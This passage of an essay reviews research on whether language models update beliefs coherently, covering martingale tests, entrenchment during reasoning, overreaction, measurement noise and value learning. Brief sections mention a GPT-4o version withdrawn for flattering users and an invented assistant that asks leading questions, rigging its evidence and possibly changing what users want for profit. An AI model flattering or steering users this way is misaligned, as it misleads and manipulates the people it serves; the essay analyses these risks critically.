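| Model | Forecasting, step by step | Forecasting, debate | Values, step by step | Values, debate | Papers, step by step | Papers, debate |
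|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | −0.044 | 0.067 | 0.094 | 0.073 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | −0.093 | 0.116 | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | −0.020 | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.088 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.104 | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.175 |
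| Average | 0.031 | −0.014 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.123 |

Every step-by-step score here is statistically significant except GPT-4o's in forecasting. With debate, only Maverick's scores on values and papers and GPT-4o's score on papers are significant. The researchers conclude from an analysis of all the data pooled together that debate reduces entrenchment. In the table, debate clearly reduces it only in forecasting, and the average slope in paper review is higher with debate.

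They repeated every test with an instruction to think critically and with an instruction to argue only for the existing belief. Step-by-step reasoning gave a positive slope in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instruction. All three exceptions came from paper review under the instruction to argue for the existing belief, where entrenchment should have been strongest. The use of a judge may explain this. If a model argues strongly for accepting every paper, it will move the judge towards acceptance from any starting point, and the lowest beliefs will rise the most.

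Across all three kinds of instruction, the researchers report average step-by-step scores of 0.103 for values, 0.086 for paper review and 0.037 for forecasting. They appear to have counted three negative slopes as positive in the paper-review average. With the negative signs restored, it is 0.057.

### Opinions about claims and beliefs about people

Each value-laden proposition was a strongly held view that someone had posted on r/ChangeMyView for others to challenge. The judge gave the probability that the proposition would be "resolved" one way rather than the other. The researchers describe the forum but do not list the propositions. An invented example is "Voting should be compulsory."

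No event will resolve a contested claim about values the way an election resolves a forecast. A probability of 70% might express how strongly a reader agrees with the claim, or how likely she thinks careful reflection would be to support it. The martingale rule clearly applies to a proposition with a fixed truth value. If the number only measures agreement, a predictable change is harder to call an error.

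A value learner instead needs beliefs about particular people, such as "Maria wants voting to be compulsory", and the evidence for that belief is what Maria says and does. An AI could hold stubborn opinions about voting and still update properly on evidence about Maria, or update properly about voting but not about Maria. The models in the study also gained nothing from reaching one answer rather than another, so a positive slope is not evidence that they were steering towards a convenient conclusion.

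On these questions, all 18 combinations of model and instruction nevertheless gave a positive and significant slope with step-by-step reasoning, and each slope was higher than the same model's in forecasting. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, had an average slope of 0.051 across the three instructions, less than half the others' average of 0.112. One such model is too few to generalise from, but this result suggests that the higher slopes may not carry over to newer models, most of which have had similar training.

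The instructions had surprisingly little effect. On values, the average slope was 0.095 with the instruction to think critically, 0.100 with no instruction, and 0.112 with the instruction to argue only for the existing belief. In forecasting, the averages were 0.018, 0.031 and 0.062. A measure of entrenchment ought to rise sharply when a model argues for only one side. Perhaps the models already argued that way about values without being told to, or perhaps the slope on these questions mostly reflects something other than entrenchment.

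The researchers also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered its users. On values, its step-by-step slope was 0.070, compared with 0.067 for the version in the table. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but the two versions scored about the same despite the withdrawn one's known bias. Flattery means adjusting to what a particular user wants to hear, and no user took part in these tests.

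### Entrenchment or a timid first answer

A positive slope could also arise because a model's first answers are too cautious and its reasoning then corrects them. Even slight caution can have this effect. A model that starts at 86% when the evidence justifies 90%, and at 14% when it justifies 10%, will have a slope of about 0.1 if it ends at the justified figures. Developers often train chat models to be even-handed about controversial subjects, so overly cautious first answers would not be surprising on the value-laden questions.

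Underreaction is another possible cause. A model that makes only part of the warranted update at each step will tend to keep moving in the same direction as it accounts for the rest of the argument.

Where the answers are known, accuracy helps to separate these explanations, since making an underconfident answer more confident should improve a forecast and entrenchment should make it worse. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In forecasting, larger Martingale Scores went with worse accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25.

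This favours entrenchment, though not decisively. The comparison is between combinations of model and instruction, so anything that makes a model reason badly could separately raise the slope and lower the accuracy. The researchers accounted for differences between models, domains, techniques and instructions, which rules out some of these alternative explanations. They also found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, which suggests that at least some of the sharpening was justified.

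The link with accuracy did not appear in paper review, which the researchers attribute to the randomness of acceptance decisions. Accuracy cannot be measured for the value-laden questions, so the study cannot show whether the models were entrenched or had merely started out too cautiously.

When the answers are known, researchers can also check the size of every update. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in certain cancer cells. They revealed up to 16 experimental results one at a time, then compared each change in a model's log odds with the change in how often such hypotheses were true. The slope of this relationship is 1 if updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large.

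The models overreacted, including the two most advanced in the study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* also reports overreaction rather than entrenchment in models that choose their own experiments.

Igoe and colleagues describe the models' probabilities as underconfident, meaning too low. Half the hypotheses were true, but the models leaned towards "not supported". Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones reasonably well, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for assigning every hypothesis a probability of 50%.

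### A push that the slope ignores

The Martingale Score cannot detect a lean towards one answer, because a regression slope measures only differences between cases. If the household robot's belief in "quick dinners" rose by 0.1 in every home, the slope would be zero and the intercept, $\beta_0$, would be 0.1. The researchers prove that a Bayesian's intercept should also be zero, but they report only slopes.

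An auditor would do better to look at the average change in belief than at the intercept alone. The average change equals the intercept plus the slope times the average starting belief. If beliefs start at an average of 1/2 and spread out symmetrically with a slope of 0.1, the intercept is −0.05 even though beliefs don't lean towards either answer. The average change is −0.05 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.

If every belief starts at exactly 1/2, the slope is undefined because the starting beliefs don't vary. The excess movement test fails too, so only the drift test is left.

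On r/ChangeMyView, a rise in the judge's average belief would mean that reasoning brings it closer to the posters' views. That could be a sign of a tendency to agree with whatever view a model is shown. To find a lean towards a particular set of values, an auditor would first have to sort the propositions by the side they favour. Otherwise, a rise in belief that "Voting should be compulsory" and a fall in belief that "Voting should be voluntary" would cancel out.

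### Learning from its own answers

Another martingale check tests whether a model's predictions stay the same, on average, after the model adds its own invented data to what it has seen. This check requires no judge or new evidence.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, introduce the martingale constraint with a medical trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A language model could predict the result for patient 51 directly, or it could first invent results for some of the other patients and add them to its prompt. The invented results provide no new information, so the average prediction over many sets of them should match the direct one.

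A Bayesian passes this check automatically. Suppose she starts out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and then sees 30 heads in 50 tosses. Her probability of heads on the next toss is 31/52. If she imagines that toss, her next prediction will be 32/53 after heads and 31/53 after tails. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, they average

$$\frac{31}{52}\cdot\frac{32}{53}+\frac{21}{52}\cdot\frac{31}{53}=\frac{31}{52}.$$

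The check also rules out an explanation for failure that applied to Molavi's learner, a wrong model of the evidence, because the language model's own probabilities generate the data. The test measures whether the language model's beliefs are consistent with its own expectations, so a model with absurd beliefs will pass if it is consistent about them.

Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 and Mistral to GPT-4 on three artificial tasks:

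- **Coin tosses.** After 50 real tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed with coins that landed heads 30% or 50% of the time. With 100 generated tosses, failures became more common.
- **Bell-curve data.** After 100 real numbers from a normal distribution, the models generated 50 more. All of them except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
- **Medical records.** The records described, in words, whether each patient had a symptom and a disease. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

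Failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than failures on short ones, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it will make at least one in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. The researchers therefore relied mainly on short sequences. They suggest that training models to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the largest GPT-3 model.

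In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions, a more typical use of a language model than generating random numbers. They had a model answer one question repeatedly, adding each answer to its prompt. Since only a few letters could count as answers, they could read the model's exact probability for each one instead of estimating it from samples.

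Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. To reduce the drift, Kim and colleagues collected a few answers to the question in the normal way and put them in the prompt at the start. They also trained models to make their early predictions match the ones they made a few answers later, which reduced the drift much more.

They interpret the settled probabilities as the belief the model really holds, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a test of common sense, Llama answered 78% of questions correctly when asked directly, but its settled answers were right only 50% of the time. With five ordinary answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78%. The instruction to keep answering apparently disturbed the model's beliefs, and they did not recover when its answers settled.

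A stable average is also a weaker condition than the martingale property, as Kim and colleagues point out. Suppose a model picks A or B at random and then alternates. Averaged over many runs, its probability of A is 1/2 at every step, but in any single run its first answer determines all the later ones. Less drift also doesn't guarantee better calibration. After the extra training, calibration improved on some tests and worsened on others, depending on how many ordinary answers the prompt contained.

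### Comparing updates with Bayes' rule

Other researchers calculate what a model's next belief should be and compare it with the actual one. This requires more information than a martingale test but shows the size and direction of the errors.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares how language models change their beliefs with the changes implied by the models' own probabilities. In one example, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers," which may shift the odds that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. By Bayes' rule, the log odds should change by the logarithm of how many times likelier the model finds the remark from an Austen reader than from a Shakespeare reader. The researchers measured the correlation between these expected changes and the actual ones over 6,460 cases.

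The correlation rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2, with 0.14 billion parameters, to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Across all the models, it was closely related to the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But a correlation doesn't measure how far beliefs move. The slopes that Imran and colleagues list for the smallest and largest models in each family are between 0.30 and 0.48, so these models' beliefs moved less than half as far as they should have.

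The cause is uncertain, but the researchers suspect it relates to how improbable the evidence sentences were compared with the authors' names. If the underreaction is real, it would tend to make Martingale Scores positive even without confirmation bias. All these models had been trained only to predict text and had no later training as assistants.

Newer models do much better when they can reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds of fictional proteins and gave each model all the probabilities it needed to identify a protein from experimental results. Without reasoning, all five models they tested ended up assigning the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came very close to the Bayesian answer.

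In worlds too complicated for an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a computer simulation but, without a way to run one, made up the output or used crude approximations. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

Filbry and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and an older Qwen model for probabilities of related events and checked for contradictions, such as 60% for an event and 50% for its opposite. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the answers usually contradicted each other in more than half of the cases. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma. An auditor who records a belief stream by starting a new chat for each measurement may therefore mistake these contradictions for changes of belief. But in a single conversation, earlier answers remain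 in the model's context, and later answers may stay close to them.

A model can also give the same probability but respond very differently to new evidence, depending on how it received the old evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of how many were heads. They then added new tosses to see how many it took to balance the old ones. A Bayesian would need 64 in both cases. The nine models needed between 20 and 53 after the full record and between 9 and 151 after the summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

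Suppose 16 new tosses arrive. A Bayesian gives them about 20% of the weight in her new estimate. A model that treats the summary as worth 9 tosses gives them 64%, and one that treats it as worth 151 gives them under 10%. A martingale test on this one update would detect neither error. If the old estimate was sound, the new tosses match it on average, so the expected estimate stays the same regardless of how much weight the tosses get. The error shows only in later updates, when an estimate that moved too far tends to fall back and one that moved too little tends to keep moving in the same direction.

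An assistant that stores summaries of its user's choices could therefore form a belief about the user that is much too easy or much too hard to change. Reasoning largely solved the problem in these experiments. When a model first wrote out the counts, 64 tosses carried the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses in either form. But the model then relied on the counts it had written, even when they were wrong.

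### Inferring what a traveller wants

Of these tests, the closest to value learning is one in which the model's beliefs are about what a simulated traveller wants. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds. The traveller has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. After each recommendation, the model is shown which flight the traveller likes best.

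The researchers compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B: one with no special training for the task, one trained on the traveller's true choices, and one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including those that turned out to be wrong. The first agreed with the Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, as expected by chance. Training on true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%.

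They also used simple statistical models, called probes, to read beliefs about the traveller from the network's internal activity. To test whether the model acted on these beliefs, they altered the activity to represent a different belief and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. Chance performance was 50%. The Bayesian-trained version responded correctly 77% of the time, and the version trained on true choices did so 52% of the time.

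When the researchers put the decoded beliefs into the formula for an ideal recommendation, agreement with the Bayesian rose to 86% for the Bayesian-trained version and 78% for the version trained on true choices. The latter therefore held information about the traveller that its recommendations did not fully use. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap in games, where internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule more closely than stated ones in the early rounds. Over longer games, updating became less Bayesian.

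An auditor could get different belief streams from the same model by recording its recommendations, its stated probabilities or its internal activity. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared beliefs directly with the Bayesian answer and did not run a martingale test. The traveller in their study chooses the same flight whatever the model recommends, so the model cannot influence the evidence about what the traveller wants.

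## Language models that choose their own experiments

An assistant that is learning what its user wants has to decide what to ask next. In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the evidence and the model only had to update on it. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Mattias Akke, Soojung Yang and colleagues apply martingale tests to models that pick their own chemistry and biology experiments. They find that the models overreact to the results. But errors in measuring beliefs can make even a perfect Bayesian appear to overreact, so the strength of this finding depends on how well the researchers dealt with those errors.

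### Ten rounds in a simulated laboratory

Akke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each run, a model had ten rounds to find the best combination of ingredients for some purpose. It proposed three to ten combinations per round and saw how well each one worked before the next round. The researchers looked up the results in seven existing datasets instead of running new experiments.

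| Purpose | What the model chooses | Combinations on record |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a protein (two datasets) | Amino acids at four positions | 159,129 and 149,361 |
| Direct arylation, a chemical reaction | Base, ligand, solvent, temperature and concentration | 1,728 |
| Aryl amination, a chemical reaction | Aryl halide, additive, base and ligand | 792 |
| Peptides that assemble themselves | Three amino acids | 8,000 |
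| Molecules for organic solar cells | Three kinds of molecular fragment | 301 |
| Metal catalysts | Proportions of several metals | 2,121 |

Three prompt modes gave the models different amounts of background knowledge. The default prompt described the task and used the real names of the ingredients. The alias prompt kept their chemical properties but replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1". The blind prompt removed the chemistry, so the direct arylation task became a choice among plants, vehicles and animals, with options such as spruce, coupe and dingo.

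The researchers dropped an eighth dataset, on perovskites, because the models seemed to have memorised it. The models always proposed one of the three best combinations in the first round with the default prompt, but stopped doing so with the alias prompt.

### Reading beliefs from reasoning and from actions

For each choice, such as which ligand to use, the researchers used two methods to estimate the probability that a model gave to each option being part of the best combination. In the first, a judge, GPT-5-mini, read the model's reasoning and divided 100% among the options. The researchers told it to estimate what the model believed, whereas the judge in *Martingale Score* gave its own probability.

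The other estimate came from the model's proposals. If there are $n$ options and the model proposes $b$ combinations, an option that appears in $k$ of them gets a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+b}.$$

With 12 ligands and five proposals, a ligand that appears three times gets 4/17, or about 24%. Even a ligand that appears in all five gets only 35%, so this estimate can't show that a model is nearly certain.

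The two estimates had a correlation of 0.759 across 673,702 beliefs, which came from 13,484 pieces of reasoning in 1,350 runs. This analysis leaves out the metal catalysts because their mixtures were too hard to break down into separate beliefs. The two estimates are not independent, since the judge could often see the model's final choices in the reasoning, and this may explain some of the agreement. But the judge didn't simply copy those choices, because in 35% of rounds an option with the highest judged probability appeared in none of the proposals.

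A researcher's actions can also differ from her beliefs for good reasons. A chemist who tries a different ligand every week may consider them all equally promising throughout. If we inferred her beliefs from her actions, her belief in each ligand would seem to jump when she tried it and drop a week later, and a martingale test would wrongly count this as overreaction.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) directly compared models' stated beliefs with their actions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, then in a separate chat asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects everything a model knows about the patient, also knowing its action should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. The action added some information in all 16 combinations of model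 and medical task, though usually not much for the stronger models. Taking it into account reduced prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

Yamin and colleagues also ran a martingale check that requires no new evidence. They asked models for the probability of a condition, its probability given each possible value of a further fact about the patient, and the probability of each value. The average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each value, should equal the first answer. The gap was usually much larger for the models than for a statistical baseline trained on the true probabilities. This check gives an auditor the learner's own expectations about what it might see next, which an ordinary belief stream lacks.

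Actions can depart even further from beliefs in weaker models. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the small model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid with a key and a locked door. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still chose to move into it. Using beliefs decoded from the network's activity, they estimated that reasoning reduced the value lost through mismatches between beliefs and actions from 0.47 to 0.27. This estimate is rough because the preferences they inferred for the model predicted only 45% of its actions after reasoning, with four actions to choose from.

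### Overreaction in every prompt mode

Akke and colleagues found positive excess movement and a negative Martingale Score in all three prompt modes and at every update. The models tended to lower their ratings of options they had rated highly and raise their ratings of options they had rated poorly. Beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones. The researchers conclude that the models discard most of their prior beliefs as soon as they see data. They found the same result for beliefs based on actions.

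The slope and the excess movement are not independent evidence here. The probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, so they can't drift overall, and without drift a negative slope guarantees positive excess movement before any correction for noise.

A large first update isn't a fault in itself, since a Bayesian with no data may also learn most from the first results. Under the blind prompt, a model has no reason to prefer a coupe to a pickup in the first round, so each of the 12 vehicles should have a probability of 1/12. But the model has to propose something, and if the judge gives extra weight to whichever vehicles it happens to propose, that weight will tend to disappear in the next round and look like overreaction.

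### How noise imitates overreaction

Suppose an auditor can't see a belief $p$, only a reading $b=p+e$. The error $e$ averages zero, has variance $s$ and is independent of the belief and of all other errors. If $p'$ and $e'$ are the next belief and the next error, the observed change is

$$b'-b=(p'-p)+e'-e.$$

The error $e$ raises the first reading and lowers the change that follows. A reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, even if the belief stays the same. For a perfect Bayesian, the true change is uncorrelated with $p$, so the covariance between the observed change and the first reading is $-s$. The variance of the readings is $\mathrm{Var}(p)+s$, which gives a slope of

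$$-\frac{s}{\mathrm{Var}(p)+s}.$$

If beliefs have a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points) and errors have a variance of 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 5 points), the slope is −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06. Fairly small errors are therefore enough to make a perfect Bayesian appear to overreact.

Noise also increases excess movement. The difference between two independent errors has variance $2s$, which is added to the squared change at every step. Noise lowers measured uncertainty by the same $s$ at every date, so this effect cancels out when the auditor subtracts one date's uncertainty from another's. In the example, noise adds 0.005 per update, or 0.05 over ten updates, which is a fifth of the movement expected from a belief that starts at 1/2 and ends in certainty.

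Augenblick and Rabin found smaller effects in their simulations, because the reporting errors they simulated shrink as beliefs approach 0 or 1. They simulated a Bayesian who starts at 1/2 and receives 20 signals, each right three quarters of the time. The normalised statistic was 1.022 when 95% of reports of a 1/2 belief fell within 5 percentage points of it, and 1.084 when 95% fell within 10 points.

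The effect of rounding is less predictable. In the same setting, rounding beliefs to the nearest 5% gave a statistic of 1.001, and rounding to the nearest 10% gave 1.094. With rounding kept at 5%, the statistic ranged from 0.986 to 1.050 as the strength of the signals changed. An auditor therefore can't correct for rounding by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Using an older reading as an instrument

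Akke and colleagues remove the bias in the slope with the help of the reading before last. Let $b_{t-1}$, $b_t$ and $b_{t+1}$ be three successive readings. The change from $b_t$ to $b_{t+1}$ contains the errors in those two readings, but not the error in $b_{t-1}$. The repaired slope is

$$\tilde M=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b_{t+1}-b_t,\;b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\;b_{t-1})}.$$

For a perfect Bayesian, the numerator is zero however noisy the readings are, because neither the old belief nor the old measurement error can predict the change. The denominator corrects the scale, so if beliefs change by −0.1 times their current level, apart from a constant and unpredictable news, the formula gives −0.1.

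Excess movement needs a different correction. The error in the middle reading enters two successive changes with opposite signs, so for a Bayesian the product of those changes averages $-s$. Multiplying this average by −2 gives an estimate of the noise to subtract. If a model overreacts and then falls back, its successive changes also have opposite signs, so the correction subtracts some real overreaction along with the noise. This makes the positive excess movement that remained after the correction more convincing.

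To check both repairs, the researchers simulated 300 runs by a perfect Bayesian, with about as much noise as they had estimated in the judge's readings. The repairs changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and excess movement per update from 0.024 to −0.001. The simulated errors were independent, so this confirms that the formulas work under that condition, but not that the judge's errors meet it.

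The repair would not fully correct an error that lasts for a few rounds and then fades. For example, the judge might overrate whichever ligand a model is discussing, and the model might discuss the same one for several rounds. Suppose half of each error carries over to the next reading. With the variances from the worked example, a perfect Bayesian would then have a slope of about −0.015 with the repair and −0.03 without it. A permanent error would do no harm, because it cancels out of every change.

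The repair has other limits:

- **Beliefs near 0 or 1.** Errors can't average zero at the boundary, since a reading of a belief of 0 can only be too high. The repair still worked in a simulation with many extreme beliefs, but this depends on the size of the errors.
- **Beliefs that change completely.** If the old reading barely predicts the current one, the denominator will be close to zero and the result will be unstable.
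- **The first update.** There is no earlier reading to use, so the formula can't give a repaired slope for the update at which beliefs moved most.

A judge that consistently exaggerates would be a more serious problem, because it would make a Bayesian seem overconfident and then appear to correct herself. Akke and colleagues report Brier scores of about 0.30, which they take to mean that either the models or the judge were overconfident. But these scores are hard to interpret because the judge estimated the probability that each option was the single best, while the researchers counted every option in the top third as correct. With 20 options, a judge that gave each one 5% would also score about 0.3. So exaggeration by the judge could still explain some of the overreaction.

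The repair can also remove too much. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person whose actual beliefs swing at random is not Bayesian, so the test should detect these swings. If they last only one round, the lagged reading filters them out along with the judge's mistakes. An auditor could separate the two by having the judge read the same reasoning several times, and then having the model reason several times from the same evidence. Variation between the judge's readings is measurement error, and any additional variation between the model's attempts comes from the model. This matters for a value learner because an assistant whose view of its user changes at random may act on each change.

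### Reasoning without data and learning from it

The models in *Martingale Score*, which reasoned without new data, mostly had positive slopes. The study did not correct for noise. Independent noise lowers slopes, so it can't have produced these results by itself, but it may have made the entrenchment look smaller than it was. With the variances from the worked example, an observed slope of 0.03 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.09.

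The same model might become more entrenched in an opinion as it reasons without new data, then give new data too much weight when it arrives. The overreaction doesn't seem to come from a lack of background knowledge, because it was similar with real chemical names and with the blind prompt. *BayesBench* (2026) also found that larger models could update too far in a coin task. However, the studies of entrenchment and overreaction used different models, questions and judges, and neither isolated the effect of new data.

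An auditor should therefore analyse changes during reasoning separately from changes after new evidence. If an assistant's beliefs become more extreme while it thinks and less extreme after its user speaks, the combined slope could be close to zero.

### Why choosing the evidence does no harm

A correct Bayesian can't expect to push her beliefs in a chosen direction by picking convenient experiments. Her choice depends only on what she already knows, so she learns nothing new about the proposition by making it. Whichever experiment she picks, her belief is still $p$ when it begins, and her expected posterior is also $p$. Augenblick and Rabin's model allows for such choices, because the probabilities of the next signal may depend on all the earlier ones.

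Suppose the learner from the running example, who starts at 1/2 and receives signals that are right three quarters of the time, hopes for a high signal. She stops if the first signal is high and otherwise takes one more. Half the time she stops immediately with a belief of 3/4. With probability 3/16, she gets a low signal and then a high one, and returns to 1/2. With probability 5/16, she gets two low signals and ends at 1/10. Her average final belief is

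$$\frac12\cdot\frac34+\frac3{16}\cdot\frac12+\frac5{16}\cdot\frac1{10}=\frac12.$$

Repeating the experiment after a low signal does not shift her average final belief, as long as she counts both signals. If she instead discards the first low signal and treats the second as her only evidence, she ends at 3/4 after low and high, and at 1/4 after two low signals, so her average final belief rises to about 0.59.

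The model chooses its test before seeing the result, so the choice can also serve as an instrument. An auditor could check whether the model's belief in an option rises, on average, after it decides to test that option. A rise could mean that the model interprets its own tests too favourably, although a prior that was too low would also produce one. The check would be worth running on language models because *BayesBench* reports that active engagement can bias how they accumulate evidence.

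A learner can choose experiments badly without breaking the martingale rule. The models that Akke and colleagues tested kept proposing combinations close to ones they had already tried, although they mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning. Telling them to consider the whole range of options made little difference. The models explored more when the researchers gave them a statistical tool and removed the list of past results from the prompt.

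In direct arylation, GPT-5.4 used the best ligand, CgMe-PPh, in 48.5% of its proposals with the blind prompt but only 5.6% with the default prompt. It used the much better-known ligand X-Phos in 63.3% of its proposals with the default prompt. A model that rarely tests an option gets little direct evidence about it, so its belief in that option may hardly change, in which case the belief will contribute little to either statistic.

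Choosing evidence is harmless only if the choice doesn't change the truth. A model that looks up the yield of a reaction doesn't change the yield, but an assistant that asks people about their preferences may change those preferences.

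## An assistant that asks leading questions or changes what people want

An assistant trying to find out whether Maria wants a weekly meal plan could ask "Would you like a meal plan?" or "You'd like a meal plan, wouldn't you?" Maria is more likely to say "yes" to the second, leading question. She may agree out of politeness without wanting the plan, which means the assistant has distorted its own evidence. Or the question may make the plan appeal to her, so that the assistant changes the preference it was asking about. Martingale tests can detect distorted answers fairly well, but they are much less useful when the assistant changes what Maria wants.

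### Questions that invite a "yes"

In an invented example, half of an assistant's users want a meal plan. When it asks a leading question, those who want the plan say "yes" with probability 0.9, and those who don't say "yes" with probability 0.6. The assistant ignores the effect of its wording and assumes that every answer, "yes" or "no", is correct with probability 0.75.

Overall, 75% of users say "yes", which raises the assistant's belief from 1/2 to 3/4. The other 25% say "no", which lowers it to 1/4. The average belief afterwards is

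$$0.75\times0.75+0.25\times0.25=0.625.$$

The assistant's beliefs have drifted upwards by 0.125, although only half of its users want the plan.

A learner that accounts for the wording treats "yes" as weak evidence, because most people would say yes regardless. Its belief rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. A "no" is stronger evidence than usual and lowers the belief to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The average belief is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, so there is no drift.

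This learner also has a good reason to avoid leading questions. Each one reduces its uncertainty by 0.03 on average, about half as much as a neutral question that people answer correctly three quarters of the time. The careless assistant has no such reason, and its learning process is riggable because its average conclusion depends on how it words the question. If it earns more from users who want meal plans, it benefits from asking questions that lead users to say they want them.

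The drift produces quite different results on the excess-movement test depending on where the assistant's belief starts. The table assumes that each starting belief matches the true share of users who want the plan.

| Belief before | Users who say "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Average belief after | Drift | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69% | 0.563 | 0.125 | 0.427 | +0.127 | +0.051 |
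| 0.5 | 75% | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.625 | +0.125 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 0.875 | 0.438 | 0.792 | +0.092 | −0.037 |

The same push looks like overreaction when the belief starts at 0.3 and like underreaction when it starts at 0.7. An auditor who pooled equal numbers of users from these two groups would find average excess movement of only 0.007. With equal numbers from all three groups, the Martingale Score would be about −0.09, which would suggest overreaction but would not reveal that the assistant was leading people. The drift test shows an upward push in every row.

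Repeating the question would make things worse. People who don't want the plan say "yes" more often than "no", and the assistant gives both answers equal weight. If it started from a belief of 1/2 and asked each of them 25 such questions, it would end up thinking that about 85% of them probably want the plan. This assumes that the answers are independent, which is unrealistic for one person, but a similar problem could arise if an assistant kept finding new ways to suggest the same thing.

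### Allowing for the assistant's own words

To correct for leading the user, an assistant needs a model of how people respond to what it says. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the research systems that have such a model. Its assistant keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean. In principle, it multiplies each weight by the probability that a user with that intention would have replied as they did at that point in the conversation. The conversation includes the assistant's question, so this calculation would discount a "yes" to a leading question if the model of the user predicted a "yes" whatever the user meant.

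In practice, a language model estimates the weights by judging how well each intention fits the conversation. The researchers tested the assistant on a simulated user whose behavior didn't exactly match the assistant's internal model. In household planning tasks, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. These results show that an imperfect model of the user can still be useful, but they don't measure whether the assistant's beliefs drift when it asks leading questions.

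*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) describes a similar calculation for a system that infers what kind of support a person needs. For each possible need, a language model estimates how probable the person's reply would be, given what the system has just said. If the person would have agreed whatever they needed, their agreement hardly changes the system's beliefs. But the same language model runs the conversation and predicts the replies. If it underestimates how readily people agree with it, a "yes" will still change the system's beliefs too much.

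### Wants that change by themselves

A learner's beliefs can drift even if it interprets every answer correctly, because people's preferences change. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a simulated traveller with fixed preferences, so the order of the evidence didn't matter. When they shuffled the first four rounds, their trained models agreed with the ideal Bayesian about as often as before. With a real person, an assistant should usually give last week's choice more weight than last year's.

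Suppose an assistant is certain that Maria wants a meal plan today. It also knows that people who want one have a 10% chance of losing interest each week, and that they never regain it. If it receives no more evidence, it is rational for its belief that Maria currently wants the plan to fall predictably from 1 to 0.9 after one week and 0.81 after two.

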